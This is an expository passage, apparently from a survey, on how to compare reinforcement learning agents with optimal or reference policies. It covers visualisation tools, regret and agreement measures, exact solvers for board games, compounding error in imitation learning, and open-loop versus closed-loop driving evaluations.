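This happens in real experiments. Saldanha and colleagues trained agents to swing a pendulum upright and found several successful strategies, including a single swing to the left, a single swing to the right and a double swing. Averaging mirror-image left and right swings gives a path that rises straight up through the pivot, which no pendulum of fixed length can follow. The average torque is zero, which would leave the pendulum hanging down.

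A symbol's design can also introduce averaging. One of Groß and colleagues' glyphs, meant to show how certain the policy is, is based on the sum of all acceleration directions, each multiplied by the scaled value of accelerating that way. If left and right are equally good and every other action is worth zero, the sum is zero and the glyph is round and black. It then looks like the symbol for keeping the current velocity, even though that could be the only action that hits the wall.

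Differences in timing produce similar errors. If the agent brakes sharply in every run, but at a different moment each time, the average shows long, gentle braking that never happened. Runs of unequal length also distort the average. If failed runs end early, the later part of the average includes only the runs that lasted, so the agent appears to improve as the run goes on.

It is usually best to start by plotting each run as a thin line. If there are too many lines to read, it is better to group the runs by strategy (left or right of the obstacle, single or double swing) and average only within each group. A histogram of positions beside the obstacle would show two peaks and nothing between them.

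### Two-dimensional projections

States such as screen images or a robot's joint angles have too many dimensions to plot directly on a map. Projection methods place each state as a point on a plane, and are usually designed to keep similar states close together.

Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states, each with the activity of the 512 units in the network's last hidden layer. They compressed the 512 activations to 50 numbers per state, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that mainly tries to keep close neighbours together. They coloured the points by features such as the value estimate or the ball's position, looked at the game screens the points represented, and worked out by hand what each cluster meant.

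In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, some clusters contained the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Colouring by time exposed a weakness in the agent, which kept returning to states with only a few bricks left because the ball was bouncing in a fixed pattern without hitting any.

Such a map shows how the network represents the game. If the agent can't tell two situations apart, they appear in the same place, even if an ideal player would act differently in them. Colouring the points by the reference policy's action can reveal this, because a tight cluster with mixed colours may contain a distinction the agent has failed to learn.

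*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, 2020) describes how Vizarel projects the state, action, reward and next state together. Two points far apart on the resulting map could therefore be the same state with different actions. A map for comparing actions in similar states should use the states alone.

In a t-SNE map, the axes have no units, and the distance between two far-apart clusters means little. Separate maps of the agent's states and the reference's cannot be overlaid, because t-SNE arranges each one independently. Both sets of states should go into one projection, with colour or shape showing whether each state came from the agent or the reference.

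### Tools and their evaluations

Researchers have built several interactive tools for these plots, mostly between 2017 and 2022, and mostly for one kind of agent or task. Saulières lists five. MDPVis, DQNViz, DRLViz and DynamicsExplorer are for experts, while PolicyExplainer is for people who know little about reinforcement learning. Mishra, Soni and colleagues, who built PolicyExplainer, describe MDPVis in *Why?* (2022) as a system for debugging decision problems by interacting with a simulator.

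*DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues) shows how deep Q-networks train on Atari games, from an overview of the whole process to replays of single trajectories with the random actions marked. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) addresses robot controllers that learn in simulation and may then fail on the real machine.

None of the tools in the next table, apart from the last, compares the agent with a true optimum.

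| Tool | Main display | Reference | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRLViz, by Jaunet and colleagues | Heat map of the agent's memory over time | None | Three experts used it |
| ReLVis, by Saldanha and colleagues | Small drawings of whole runs, with state and action plots | None | Three worked examples |
| Vizarel, by Deshpande and colleagues | Linked time strips and projections | None | Preliminary opinion survey |
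| Racetrack glyph maps, by Groß and colleagues | Actions and Q-values across the track | None; compares trained policies with each other | Study with 20 people |
| PolicyExplainer, by Mishra and colleagues | Eight linked panels on states, values and reasons | The agent's own choice, labelled "optimal" | Ten students and three HIV researchers |
| Q-Learning Lab, by Jueng | Learned values and arrows on a grid | True optimum, computed in companion code | Checks against exact solutions; no users |

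PolicyExplainer's "optimal" label can seriously mislead readers. In each state, it puts a coloured border around the action that the trained agent rates highest, which may not be the best one. In one example, a robot can carry two boxes, but training has made it cautious, so it never carries more than one. PolicyExplainer marks walking past the second box as optimal and shows a slightly lower value for picking it up. Yet Mishra and colleagues list a reward of −1 for each step, so coming back for the second box lowers the return. The display explains the agent's behaviour well, but a reader who trusts the label would conclude that the robot should leave the second box behind.

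The evaluations mostly measured whether people understood or liked the displays. The students in Mishra and colleagues' study rated the visual explanations as clearer than text. They took 40 seconds on average to understand why the agent chose an action, against 98 with text, but were no faster on questions about when it takes an action. These averages leave out several text trials that the students gave up on. Users in Deshpande's survey gave an average answer of 7.5 out of 10 when asked whether they thought Vizarel would help them find bugs. Deshpande left it to later work to test whether it does.

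The Racetrack study came closer to testing skill. Participants correctly answered 84% of multiple-choice questions about single policies. When they had to find regions where extra training had made a policy worse, 95% of their answers were correct. They had the most trouble with stacked glyphs.

More recent tools serve other purposes. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes VISITOR, a 2023 system, as a general framework for exploring sequences of states. *UNIPO* (2026) interactively explains the algorithms that fine-tune language models, and *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns the runs of software-writing agents into graphs. Jueng's classroom grid, which is small enough to solve exactly, comes closest among the new tools to plotting an agent's actions beside truly optimal ones.

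## Measuring how far the agent falls short

Plots show where an agent departs from the ideal policy. To rank two agents, or to follow one agent through training, people usually reduce the difference to a single number. Four such numbers are common, and which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the number used.

For example, suppose an agent starts in the first cell of a ten-cell corridor. In every cell, it can move right, wait, or step into a pit beside the cell. Moving right or waiting gives a reward of −1. Moving right from the tenth cell also leads to the goal, which adds 20. The pit gives −20 and ends the run. Without discounting, the best policy is to move right ten times, for a return of 20 − 10 = 10.

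One agent, the faller, moves right nine times and then steps into the pit. Another, the waiter, moves right or waits with equal probability at each step, so it takes 20 steps on average to reach the goal.

### Four measures of the same two agents

The agreement rate is the share of compared steps on which the agent's action is one the reference accepts. The faller agrees with the best policy on nine of its ten steps, or 90%, and the waiter agrees on 50%. When runs differ in length, the rate depends on how it is averaged. If an agent agrees on every step of a 10-step run and on half the steps of a 90-step run, pooling the steps gives 55% and averaging the two runs gives 75%. Anyone who reports an agreement rate should state which average they used.

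The distance between actions measures how far the agent's choice is from the reference's. For a single motor force, it is the difference between the two forces. If an action has several parts, such as steering in degrees and throttle from 0 to 1, each part should first be divided by its range so that steering's larger numbers don't dominate the distance. For action probabilities, a common distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all actions. The waiter's distance from the best policy is 0.5 in every cell, while the faller's is 0 in nine cells and 1 in the last.

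In *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs*, Kash, Reyzin and Yu (2022) measure how fast a policy changes during training by taking the largest value over all states, without halving it. On this measure, the faller scores 2, the maximum, and the waiter scores 1.

Distance from the ideal action does not measure how much worse the result is. For the cart with penalty x² + u², calculating Q* shows that a push that differs from the best one by e adds 2.618e² to the total penalty. Doubling the error quadruples the added penalty, so very small errors matter little. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) use a similar relation in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* to prove that certain agents learn quickly. The relation holds for smooth problems, but not where a small error can cause a large loss, as with a car at the edge of a cliff.

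Per-step regret, V*(s) − Q*(s,a), is the expected return an action loses compared with the best action in that state. In the corridor, V* is 10 in the first cell and rises by 1 per cell to 19 in the tenth. Waiting loses 1 in any cell. Stepping into the pit from the tenth cell loses 19 − (−20) = 39.

Regret is the expected return of an optimal policy, here 10, minus the agent's expected return. The faller's return is −9 − 20 = −29, so its regret is 39. The waiter's average return is 0, so its regret is 10.

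| | Faller | Waiter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 50% |
| Largest per-step regret | 39 | 1 |
| Average return | −29 | 0 |
| Regret | 39 | 10 |

The faller looks much better by agreement but is almost four times worse by regret. Kash and colleagues make the same point about two traditions in learning theory, one that counts the steps that fall short by more than a threshold and one that adds up the shortfalls. A policy that makes fewer but larger mistakes can do better on the count and worse on the sum.

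Many theoretical papers also use "regret" for a total over all of training. Blanchet and colleagues add up the regret of the policy used in each training episode, which measures how much reward the agent lost while learning, not how good its final policy is. Kash and colleagues add up V*(s) minus the value of the agent's own policy at every state it visits. For the faller, that gap is 39 in each of the ten cells, because the fall lies ahead of it in all of them, so the sum is 390. A map coloured by this gap would show the entire corridor as bad, while a map of per-step regret would mark only the tenth cell, where the mistake happens.

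### Why per-step regrets add up to regret

In the corridor, the faller's single per-step regret equals its whole regret, and the waiter's ten expected waits at a cost of 1 each equal its regret of 10. This is true in general:

regret = average over the agent's runs of Σ γᵗ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)].

This is the performance difference identity, with an optimal policy as one of the two policies. Researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites Howard's 1960 work.

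The proof takes a few lines. Q*(sₜ,aₜ) is the average of rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁) over the possible next states. The per-step regret at step t is therefore the average of

V*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV*(sₜ₊₁).

If we multiply this by γᵗ and add up all the steps, the last term of each step cancels the first term of the next, which leaves V*(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). On average, this equals the optimal return minus the agent's return.

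The six-cell grid lets us check this with discounting. The agent that pushes against the wall in D half the time loses 0.81 with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Its discounted losses add up to 0.81 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.81 × 0.125 + …) = 0.74, which is the gap between the optimal return of 8.1 and the agent's return of 7.36.

The identity makes it possible to trace a large regret to particular actions. As Blanchet and colleagues point out, it also doesn't require choosing among several optimal policies, because they all have the same V* and Q*. But there are several ways to misapply it.

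The sum has to run over the states that the agent visits. Adding up the waiter's expected loss along the best policy's path through the corridor gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, half the true regret, because the waiter spends two steps in each cell on average. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a general form that combines the visits of one policy with the values of the other, so the best policy's visits work only with the waiter's own values. Under those values, moving right is worth 1 more than the waiter's average choice in each cell, and the total is the true regret of 10.

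The run must also end, or discounting must make the distant future negligible. Suppose moving and waiting in the corridor carried no penalty. An agent that waited forever in any cell would have zero regret at each step, since it could still collect the 20 later, but it would never earn anything. If a recording stops early, the sum must include V* of the last state, discounted to the start.

Luck is another source of error. When only the result of a move is known, regret can be estimated as V*(s) − r − γV*(s′), where s′ is the state that happened to follow, but an estimate from a single run can be misleading. In the slippery grid, where the detour from B is worth 8.1, an agent that moves right instead appears to gain 1.9 when the move succeeds and to lose 6.1 when it slides into the small exit. With a 30% chance of sliding, the average loss is 0.5, which is the true per-step regret.

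Errors in the values distort the regret of individual steps more than the total. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves a version of the identity in which any function V can replace V*. Suppose a bug gives the corridor's fifth cell a value of 4 instead of 14. Moving into the cell then seems to lose 10 and moving out seems to gain 10, so the total doesn't change. True per-step regret is never negative, so if the average over many visits to a state is clearly below zero, the values are wrong.

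Per-step regrets also look small when there are many steps. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the identity as the average per-step regret multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an average loss of 0.1 per step adds up to a regret of 10. Blanchet and colleagues explain that an action held for a shorter time has a proportionally smaller effect on value. An agent that makes 100 decisions a second will therefore have smaller per-step regrets than one that makes ten, even if it drives no better, so their losses should be compared per second.

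### Ties

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal four cells to the right and four cells up, and every step costs the same. There are 70 shortest routes. The agent goes right four times and then up four times, while the reference policy goes up whenever it can and then right. They disagree at the four cells where the agent goes right and agree at the next four, along the right-hand edge, where both go up. The agent matches the reference on only 4 of 8 steps but has zero regret, because its route is also one of the shortest.

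All 70 shortest routes are optimal, but their agreement with this reference averages 60%. Training could therefore raise the agreement rate from 50% to 100% without improving the agent.

When a state has several optimal actions, the comparison should accept any of them. The distance from the ideal policy should also take all of them into account. For action probabilities, this distance is the total probability that the agent gives to actions outside the optimal set. For a continuous control, it is the distance from the agent's action to the nearest optimal action.

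Rounding errors can break exact ties, so a program accepts every action whose per-step regret is no more than a small tolerance. The tolerance has to be well below any real loss. With a tolerance of 1 in the corridor, waiting counts as correct, and an agent that waits forever agrees with the reference at every step while its regret grows by 1 each time. By the identity, if all 100 steps of a run pass with a tolerance of 0.001, they can't add more than 0.1 to the regret.

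### Connect Four and Chomp against exact solvers

Kong and colleagues used exact solvers to grade their AlphaZero-style agents in Chomp and Connect Four. These agents combine a neural network with a search through possible moves and learn by playing against themselves. In Connect Four, the solver returns every best move, so an agent is not marked wrong for choosing one of several equally good moves.

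Chomp starts from a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the top left corner loses. The solver computes a number for each position, which is zero exactly when the player to move cannot win against perfect play. From any other position, a move is optimal if it leaves the opponent in a position numbered zero.

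Kong and colleagues plotted single games as a line of solver scores, with filled markers for optimal moves and hollow ones for mistakes. In their move-by-move record for Connect Four, each score is from the viewpoint of the player who just moved. A line drawn from those scores zigzags between positive and negative even in perfect play, because one player's win is the other's loss. Scoring every move from one player's viewpoint removes the zigzag, so the line stays flat except where a player makes a mistake.

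Here are all eight mistakes in one 39-move game that the standard agent played against itself. A score of 1 means the first player wins with their last disc, a score of 2 means they win with their second-to-last disc, and a negative score means they lose.

| Move | Player | First player's score | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1 → −1 | Win becomes loss |
| 3 | First | −1 → −2 | None, a quicker loss |
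| 4 | Second | −2 → −1 | None, a slower win |
| 9 | First | −1 → −3 | None, a quicker loss |
| 10 | Second | −3 → 0 | Win becomes draw |
| 11 | First | 0 → −2 | Draw becomes loss |
| 14 | Second | −2 → 0 | Win becomes draw |
| 22 | Second | 0 → 2 | Draw becomes loss |

The first player won. The first player's mistakes lost 7 points and the second player's lost 8, so the identity gives 1 − 7 + 8 = 2, which matches the final score. The result alone does not show that the winner's opening move gave up a winning position.

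The solver counts a slower win as a mistake, which gives the agent 31 correct moves out of 39, or 79%. If only moves that worsen the result count as mistakes, it got 34 right, or 87%. But a player in a lost position can't make the result worse, so 13 of the 34 were correct by default. Without them, the agent got 21 of 26 right, or 81%. In Chomp, the solver leaves out lost positions and counts a move as correct if it keeps the win, however slowly.

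Kong and colleagues tested two other agents besides the standard one. The first, tested only in Chomp, had a network that also took recent board positions as input. The second had an extra training term that favoured the solver's best moves. Each agent played 60 full games per board, across three random seeds. They also tested the agents on positions reached by random legal moves.

| Game and agent | Optimal moves in full games | Flawless games | Optimal moves from random positions |
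|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 (59%) |
| Connect Four, solver-trained | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 (50%) |
| Chomp 9×10, recent positions | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 (18%) |
| Chomp 9×10, solver-trained | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 (40%) |
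| Chomp 10×11, recent positions | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 (29%) |
| Chomp 10×11, solver-trained | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 (83%) |

The absence of flawless Connect Four games is a less serious failing than it may seem, because even an accurate agent would play few of them. The games averaged 36 moves, and if mistakes fell at random, an agent that was right 95% of the time would play only about one in six games of that length without a mistake.

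The timing of mistakes shows patterns that a single agreement rate can't. In Connect Four, the standard agent made its first mistake at move 0.9 on average (the opening move is move 0), while the solver-trained agent made its first at move 5.3. The standard agent's longest run of correct moves averaged 17, whereas randomly scattered mistakes would give roughly ten. Its mistakes therefore cluster, and many of them are in the opening.

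In Chomp, the two agents without solver training made a mistake on the first move of every game on the rectangular boards. On square boards, the standard agent played every winning turn correctly in the games that Kong and colleagues list. Its moves follow a strategy that doesn't work on a rectangle. It takes the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copies each of its opponent's moves on the other arm.

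The table's clearest warning against relying on full games is the solver-trained agent on the 10×11 board, which played 60 flawless games but chose a losing move in 6 of 35 random positions. It made all 793 of its graded decisions in the full games as the first player, along winning lines it had set up in that role. Its perfect agreement in those games is therefore weak evidence about positions that perfect play never reaches. The samples of random positions are small, however. For the standard agent's 33 out of 56, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 71%. An agent that erred on 5% of positions would get 34 out of 34 about one time in six.

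### What agreement would be by chance

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without the rate for random play. In the 39-move game above, every legal move was optimal on ten turns, including the last two, when only one column was open. A player choosing at random among the legal columns in the same positions would have matched the solver on 51.6% of turns. The agent matched it on 79.5%.

Removing the ten turns on which no mistake was possible lowers random play's score from 51.6% to 35% and the agent's from 79.5% to 72%. A more stable measure is the agent's lead over random play divided by the largest possible lead. This is (79.5 − 51.6) / (100 − 51.6) = 58%, with or without the ten turns.

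Random moves would also match the ideal policy more often in some games than in others. On the empty 9×10 Chomp board only two of the 90 first moves win, and on the 10×11 board only one of 110 does. The 78.5% in Connect Four and the 60.9% in Chomp are therefore not directly comparable, and the table doesn't show that the standard agent understood Connect Four better.

The best evidence on how much the baseline matters comes from a study of human chess players. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan used tablebases to grade 24.6 million moves by amateurs in online games and 880,000 by top players in tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win did not count. They left out positions in which no move could be a blunder, including lost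 positions.

For each position they computed the blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. This is also the chance that a random move is one. They found that a simple model fits the data well, in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With blunder potential β, the blunder rate is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players, which gives these blunder rates.

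| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The same amateurs would agree with the tablebase on more than 99% of moves in the safest of these positions and on fewer than 63% in the most dangerous. In the actual data, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. When Anderson and colleagues tried to predict blunders in a sample that was half blunders, blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy and the players' ratings alone gave 55%.

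Two agents should therefore face the same positions, or at least positions with similar blunder potential. A single position isn't enough, even if thousands of players have met it. Anderson and colleagues found common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

A sound move by this definition isn't always the best practical choice. Two moves may both keep a draw, but one may be much harder for the opponent to answer. The tablebase rates them as equal because its ratings are calculated for a perfect opponent, and real opponents make mistakes. In Kong and colleagues' Connect Four games, the standard agent won from 14% of the positions that the solver rated as lost for it.

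In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis plotted agreement with optimal play beside a random baseline. They trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation on the heap sizes in binary gives the optimal moves.

With five heaps, the network's top choice was optimal far more often than a random move, but with seven it was hardly better than random. Even so, the seven-heap agent's rating, based on matches against earlier versions of itself, rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. The agent was getting better at beating weak opponents without learning to find the optimal moves.

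The average also doesn't show how much an agent's play can vary between positions. At the start of the five-heap game, the network put 97.9% of its probability on the winning move. With two counters gone from the fourth heap, it put 97.4% on a losing move, and four million search simulations failed to find the only winning move.

The second half of the network estimates who is winning. Zhou and Riis report about 90% accuracy over all five-heap positions, and about 50% over 10,000 random seven-heap positions, which they describe as close to guessing. But only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move, so a program that always answered "won" would also score 90%, which makes the network's score weak evidence of learning. On seven heaps, the same program would score about 94% if the sample was drawn evenly from all positions, far above the network's 50%.

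### What to scale a gap against

A regret of 39 has no meaning on its own, because multiplying every reward by ten would make it 390. This doesn't matter when ranking agents on one task, but comparing tasks or judging whether a gap is serious requires a scale. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reviews the usual scales. In the corridor, these scales give very different impressions of the same two agents.

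| Scale | Faller | Waiter |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in reward units | 39 | 10 |
| Share of the range from best to worst, runs limited to 100 steps | 30% | 8% |
| The same with runs limited to 1,000 steps | 4% | 1% |
| Score with random play at 0 and best play at 1 | −0.22 | 0.69 |
| Gain over having no agent | −29 | 0 |

Dividing regret by the difference between the best and worst possible returns gives a number between 0 and 1, often called normalised regret. Its weakness is that it depends on the worst possible return. In the corridor, the worst agent waits until the last permitted step and then jumps into the pit, so raising the step limit lowers the worst return. This can bring the faller's normalised regret close to 0 even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

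Random play is a more natural zero for measuring what an agent has learned. An agent that picks among the three corridor actions at random returns about −22 and agrees with the best policy on a third of its steps. The faller agrees on 90% of its steps but has a lower return. Marklund and colleagues mention the best-known example of such a scale, a 2015 study of Atari games that set random play at 0 and a human player at 1. But random actions are nearly harmless in some environments and disastrous in others, so the same score can represent very different amounts of damage.

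The decision whether to use an agent at all should depend on what would happen without it. If an empty corridor earns nothing, the waiter is worth the same as no agent, and the faller does harm. Regret can't show this because it only measures how far an agent falls short of the ideal policy, and an agent with a large regret could still be very useful.

Marklund and colleagues add another reference point for judging how bad the harm is. This point, which they call orthogonal value, is the return from a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a world in a random state at each moment. The drop from the no-agent value to the orthogonal value serves as the unit of catastrophe. In their grid example, the no-agent value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that returns 3.9 has undone half of what made the situation good. They chose this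 point over the worst case because an agent with the wrong goal usually does damage as a side effect, and seldom does as much as an agent that intends harm.

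## Choosing which states to compare on

Every measure of the gap between an agent and a reference policy averages over some set of states, and the choice of states can reverse the result. Suppose an agent in the six-cell grid always goes right, while the reference goes from D to E to B and into the large exit. The agent's action is optimal in all three of those states, since right and up are equally good in E, so its agreement rate is 100%. But the agent's own run goes from D to E to F, where it pushes against the wall forever and earns nothing.

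A policy's state distribution is how often it visits each state when it chooses the actions. A comparison can use the reference policy's state distribution, the agent's, or a constructed set of states.

| Source of the states | What the comparison can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The reference's runs | Whether the agent would stay on the ideal path | What the agent does after leaving it |
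| The agent's runs | Which errors the agent makes in use, and what they cost | How it would act in states it never reaches |
| Constructed or random states | How the agent handles rare or untried situations | How often those situations arise |

### What each set of states requires

The states the reference policy visits are usually the easiest to get, and with recorded human behaviour they may be the only ones available. A log of a human driver records what the driver did in each state they reached, but not what they would have done half a metre further left. Hospital records have the same limit, since they show patients only under the treatment clinicians chose. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that matching an expert on the expert's own data guarantees agreement only around the expert's trajectories.

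To explain an agent's return, the comparison should use the states the agent visits, because per-step regrets add up to its total regret only over those states. The reference policy then has to choose actions in states it would never reach itself. A solver can do this, but a human expert may have little experience of the bad situations that a poor agent gets into.

Agreement rates on the agents' own states can also rank two agents wrongly. An agent that blunders early may spend the rest of the game in a lost position where no move can make the result worse, as in the Connect Four games. A fairer comparison pools the states from both agents' runs and records each agent's action in all of them.

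Constructed states can expose weaknesses that neither policy's runs would reveal. Random positions did this for the Chomp agent, which was flawless in full games. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish between states on the agent's path, states off it, and unreachable states. They found that deep Q-networks made poor decisions in states only slightly different from the ones on their path, even though nobody had chosen the altered states to make them fail.

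An error in an unreachable state may not matter. If someone sets a walking robot's joints to random angles, many of the poses put a leg through the floor, and neither the agent nor the reference has a sensible action there. Starting from a recorded state and taking a few random legal actions avoids most of these states.

### Compounding error

An agent can match a reference policy almost perfectly on the states the reference visits and still do badly, because one mistake can lead to states where it makes more mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get for an agent trained to copy an expert.

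Let a run last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the agent's error rate on the expert's states. Until its first mistake, the agent is in states that the expert would also have reached. The chance that it makes a mistake at some point in the run is therefore at most Tε. After the mistake, the worst that can happen is that it pays the full cost at every step, which adds at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

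T × Tε = T²ε.

Doubling the task's length can thus quadruple the damage from the same error rate. An error here is any action that differs from the expert's, even an equally good one, so the bound doesn't rule out the agent that gets stuck in F.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of leaving the reference path at each step. If it never returns, the chance that it is off the path at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, so over 100 steps it spends about 37 steps off the path on average. If it always returns immediately, it spends an average of about 1 step off the path.

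| Recovery | Steps off the path in a 100-step run | In a 200-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Returns at once | 1 | 2 |
| Returns after 5 steps on average | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Never returns | 37 | 114 |

All three agents agree with the reference on 99% of its states, so comparing them only on those states can't distinguish them. If they disagree with the reference whenever they are off the path, their agreement rates on their own 100-step runs are 99%, 95% and 63%.

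The bound for this example is 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, which is the full length of the run, so it rules nothing out. It is a worst case, but some problems do show quadratic growth, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In one example they cite, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, so a mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels it. A 1% error rate then leads to about 29 wrong items in 100.

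They also prove that if the error rate ε is measured on the agent's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert is optimal, u is the largest possible per-step regret. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than the previous one. The corridor agent that steps into the pit reaches this bound exactly. It errs on 10% of its 10 steps and u is 39, so the bound is 39 × 10 × 0.1 = 39, which equals its regret.

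For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the theoretical results are worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the controlled system is stable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case where the error doubles with each step, and shows that predicting the expert's actions from earlier states reduces the growth. So even if an agent's actions are very close to the expert's on average in the states the expert visited, its error over a long run can still be large.

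Ross and colleagues address this problem in training with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The agent runs, the expert labels every state the agent visited with the action the expert would have taken, and the agent trains on these labels and all the earlier ones. The labelling step is also the right way to compare an agent with a reference on the agent's own states.

Many experiments have found that DAgger beats behavior cloning, but compounding error may not be the whole reason. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that these experiments typically didn't isolate the effect of the training loss, and that DAgger's advantage may come from something other than the length of the task.

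### Evidence from driving

Driving researchers have tested whether an agent's scores on the reference's states predict how well it drives. In an open-loop test, the agent is given states recorded from a human drive and scored on the path it plans. In a closed-loop test, the agent drives in a simulator and has to handle the results of its own actions.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Their open-loop score measured how close a planned eight-second path was to the human driver's. Their closed-loop score covered collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road over 15 seconds of simulated driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

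| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, a car-following rule from 2000 | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds learned corrections to PDM-Closed | 84 | 92 |

Of the four planners, the one closest to the human's path drove the worst. In one scenario, the simple rule stayed safely on the road but got a low open-loop score because it picked a different lane from the human. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but within half a second of driving it was extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually left the road. Measuring distance from the human's path therefore penalised a harmless choice of lane and missed compounding error.

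A planner's open-loop score can be a poor measure of how it drives. The two PDM planners in the last rows drive the car identically, but PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score is twice the other's. Their plans differ only in the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller never uses.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results to ask the same question about newer systems. For seven methods, they compared the distance to the expert's path with the driving score in the CARLA simulator, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1, because smaller distances should go with better driving. They report −0.36, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The seven pairs of numbers in their table give −0.14, which is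 even weaker.

They also tested a rule-based score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which multiplies terms for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. Across eight methods, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 (p = 0.002). NAVSIM also uses recorded states, and the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. If its score really is a better predictor, that is because it measures a plan's consequences rather than the plan's distance from one human's choice.

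This evidence is thin. A correlation from seven methods is too uncertain to rule out a fairly strong relationship between distance and driving performance. The numbers come from different papers, whose systems also differ in their sensors, networks and training data, and driving scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model. The two correlations also use different scoring protocols, and only three methods appear in both sets. Three methods are too few to prove much, but among them the distance measure ranks the drivers in exactly the reverse order, while the rule-based score ranks them correctly.

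Despite the 0.90, the two rankings differed for the method that scored best for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It came third of eight on the NAVSIM score but fifth in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to slow, cautious driving, which loses few points in a four-second plan but can lead to missed green lights and timeouts over a whole route. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that distance-based open-loop scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

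A closed-loop test helps only if the agent is in control. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, the benchmark behind those driving scores, often replaces a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did so on more than half of all frames. On a ten-route subset, removing the override cut one model's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8 but barely changed another's, from 52.4 to 52.5. A comparison using states from the first model's original runs would largely have measured the controller's behaviour.

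### Testing the same turns from different states

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how driving models handle turns, provides the most detailed evidence on how the choice of states affects a comparison. On NAVSIM's recorded states, four models planned 86–95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. When the same models drove in three closed-loop simulators, they passed 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient.

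For one model, Gao and colleagues measured how often the plan strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions, this happened on 2–3% of frames when the model planned from the human's states and on 12% when it planned from its own. Some of the increase may be because the car was already off the human's line, rather than because the model planned worse.

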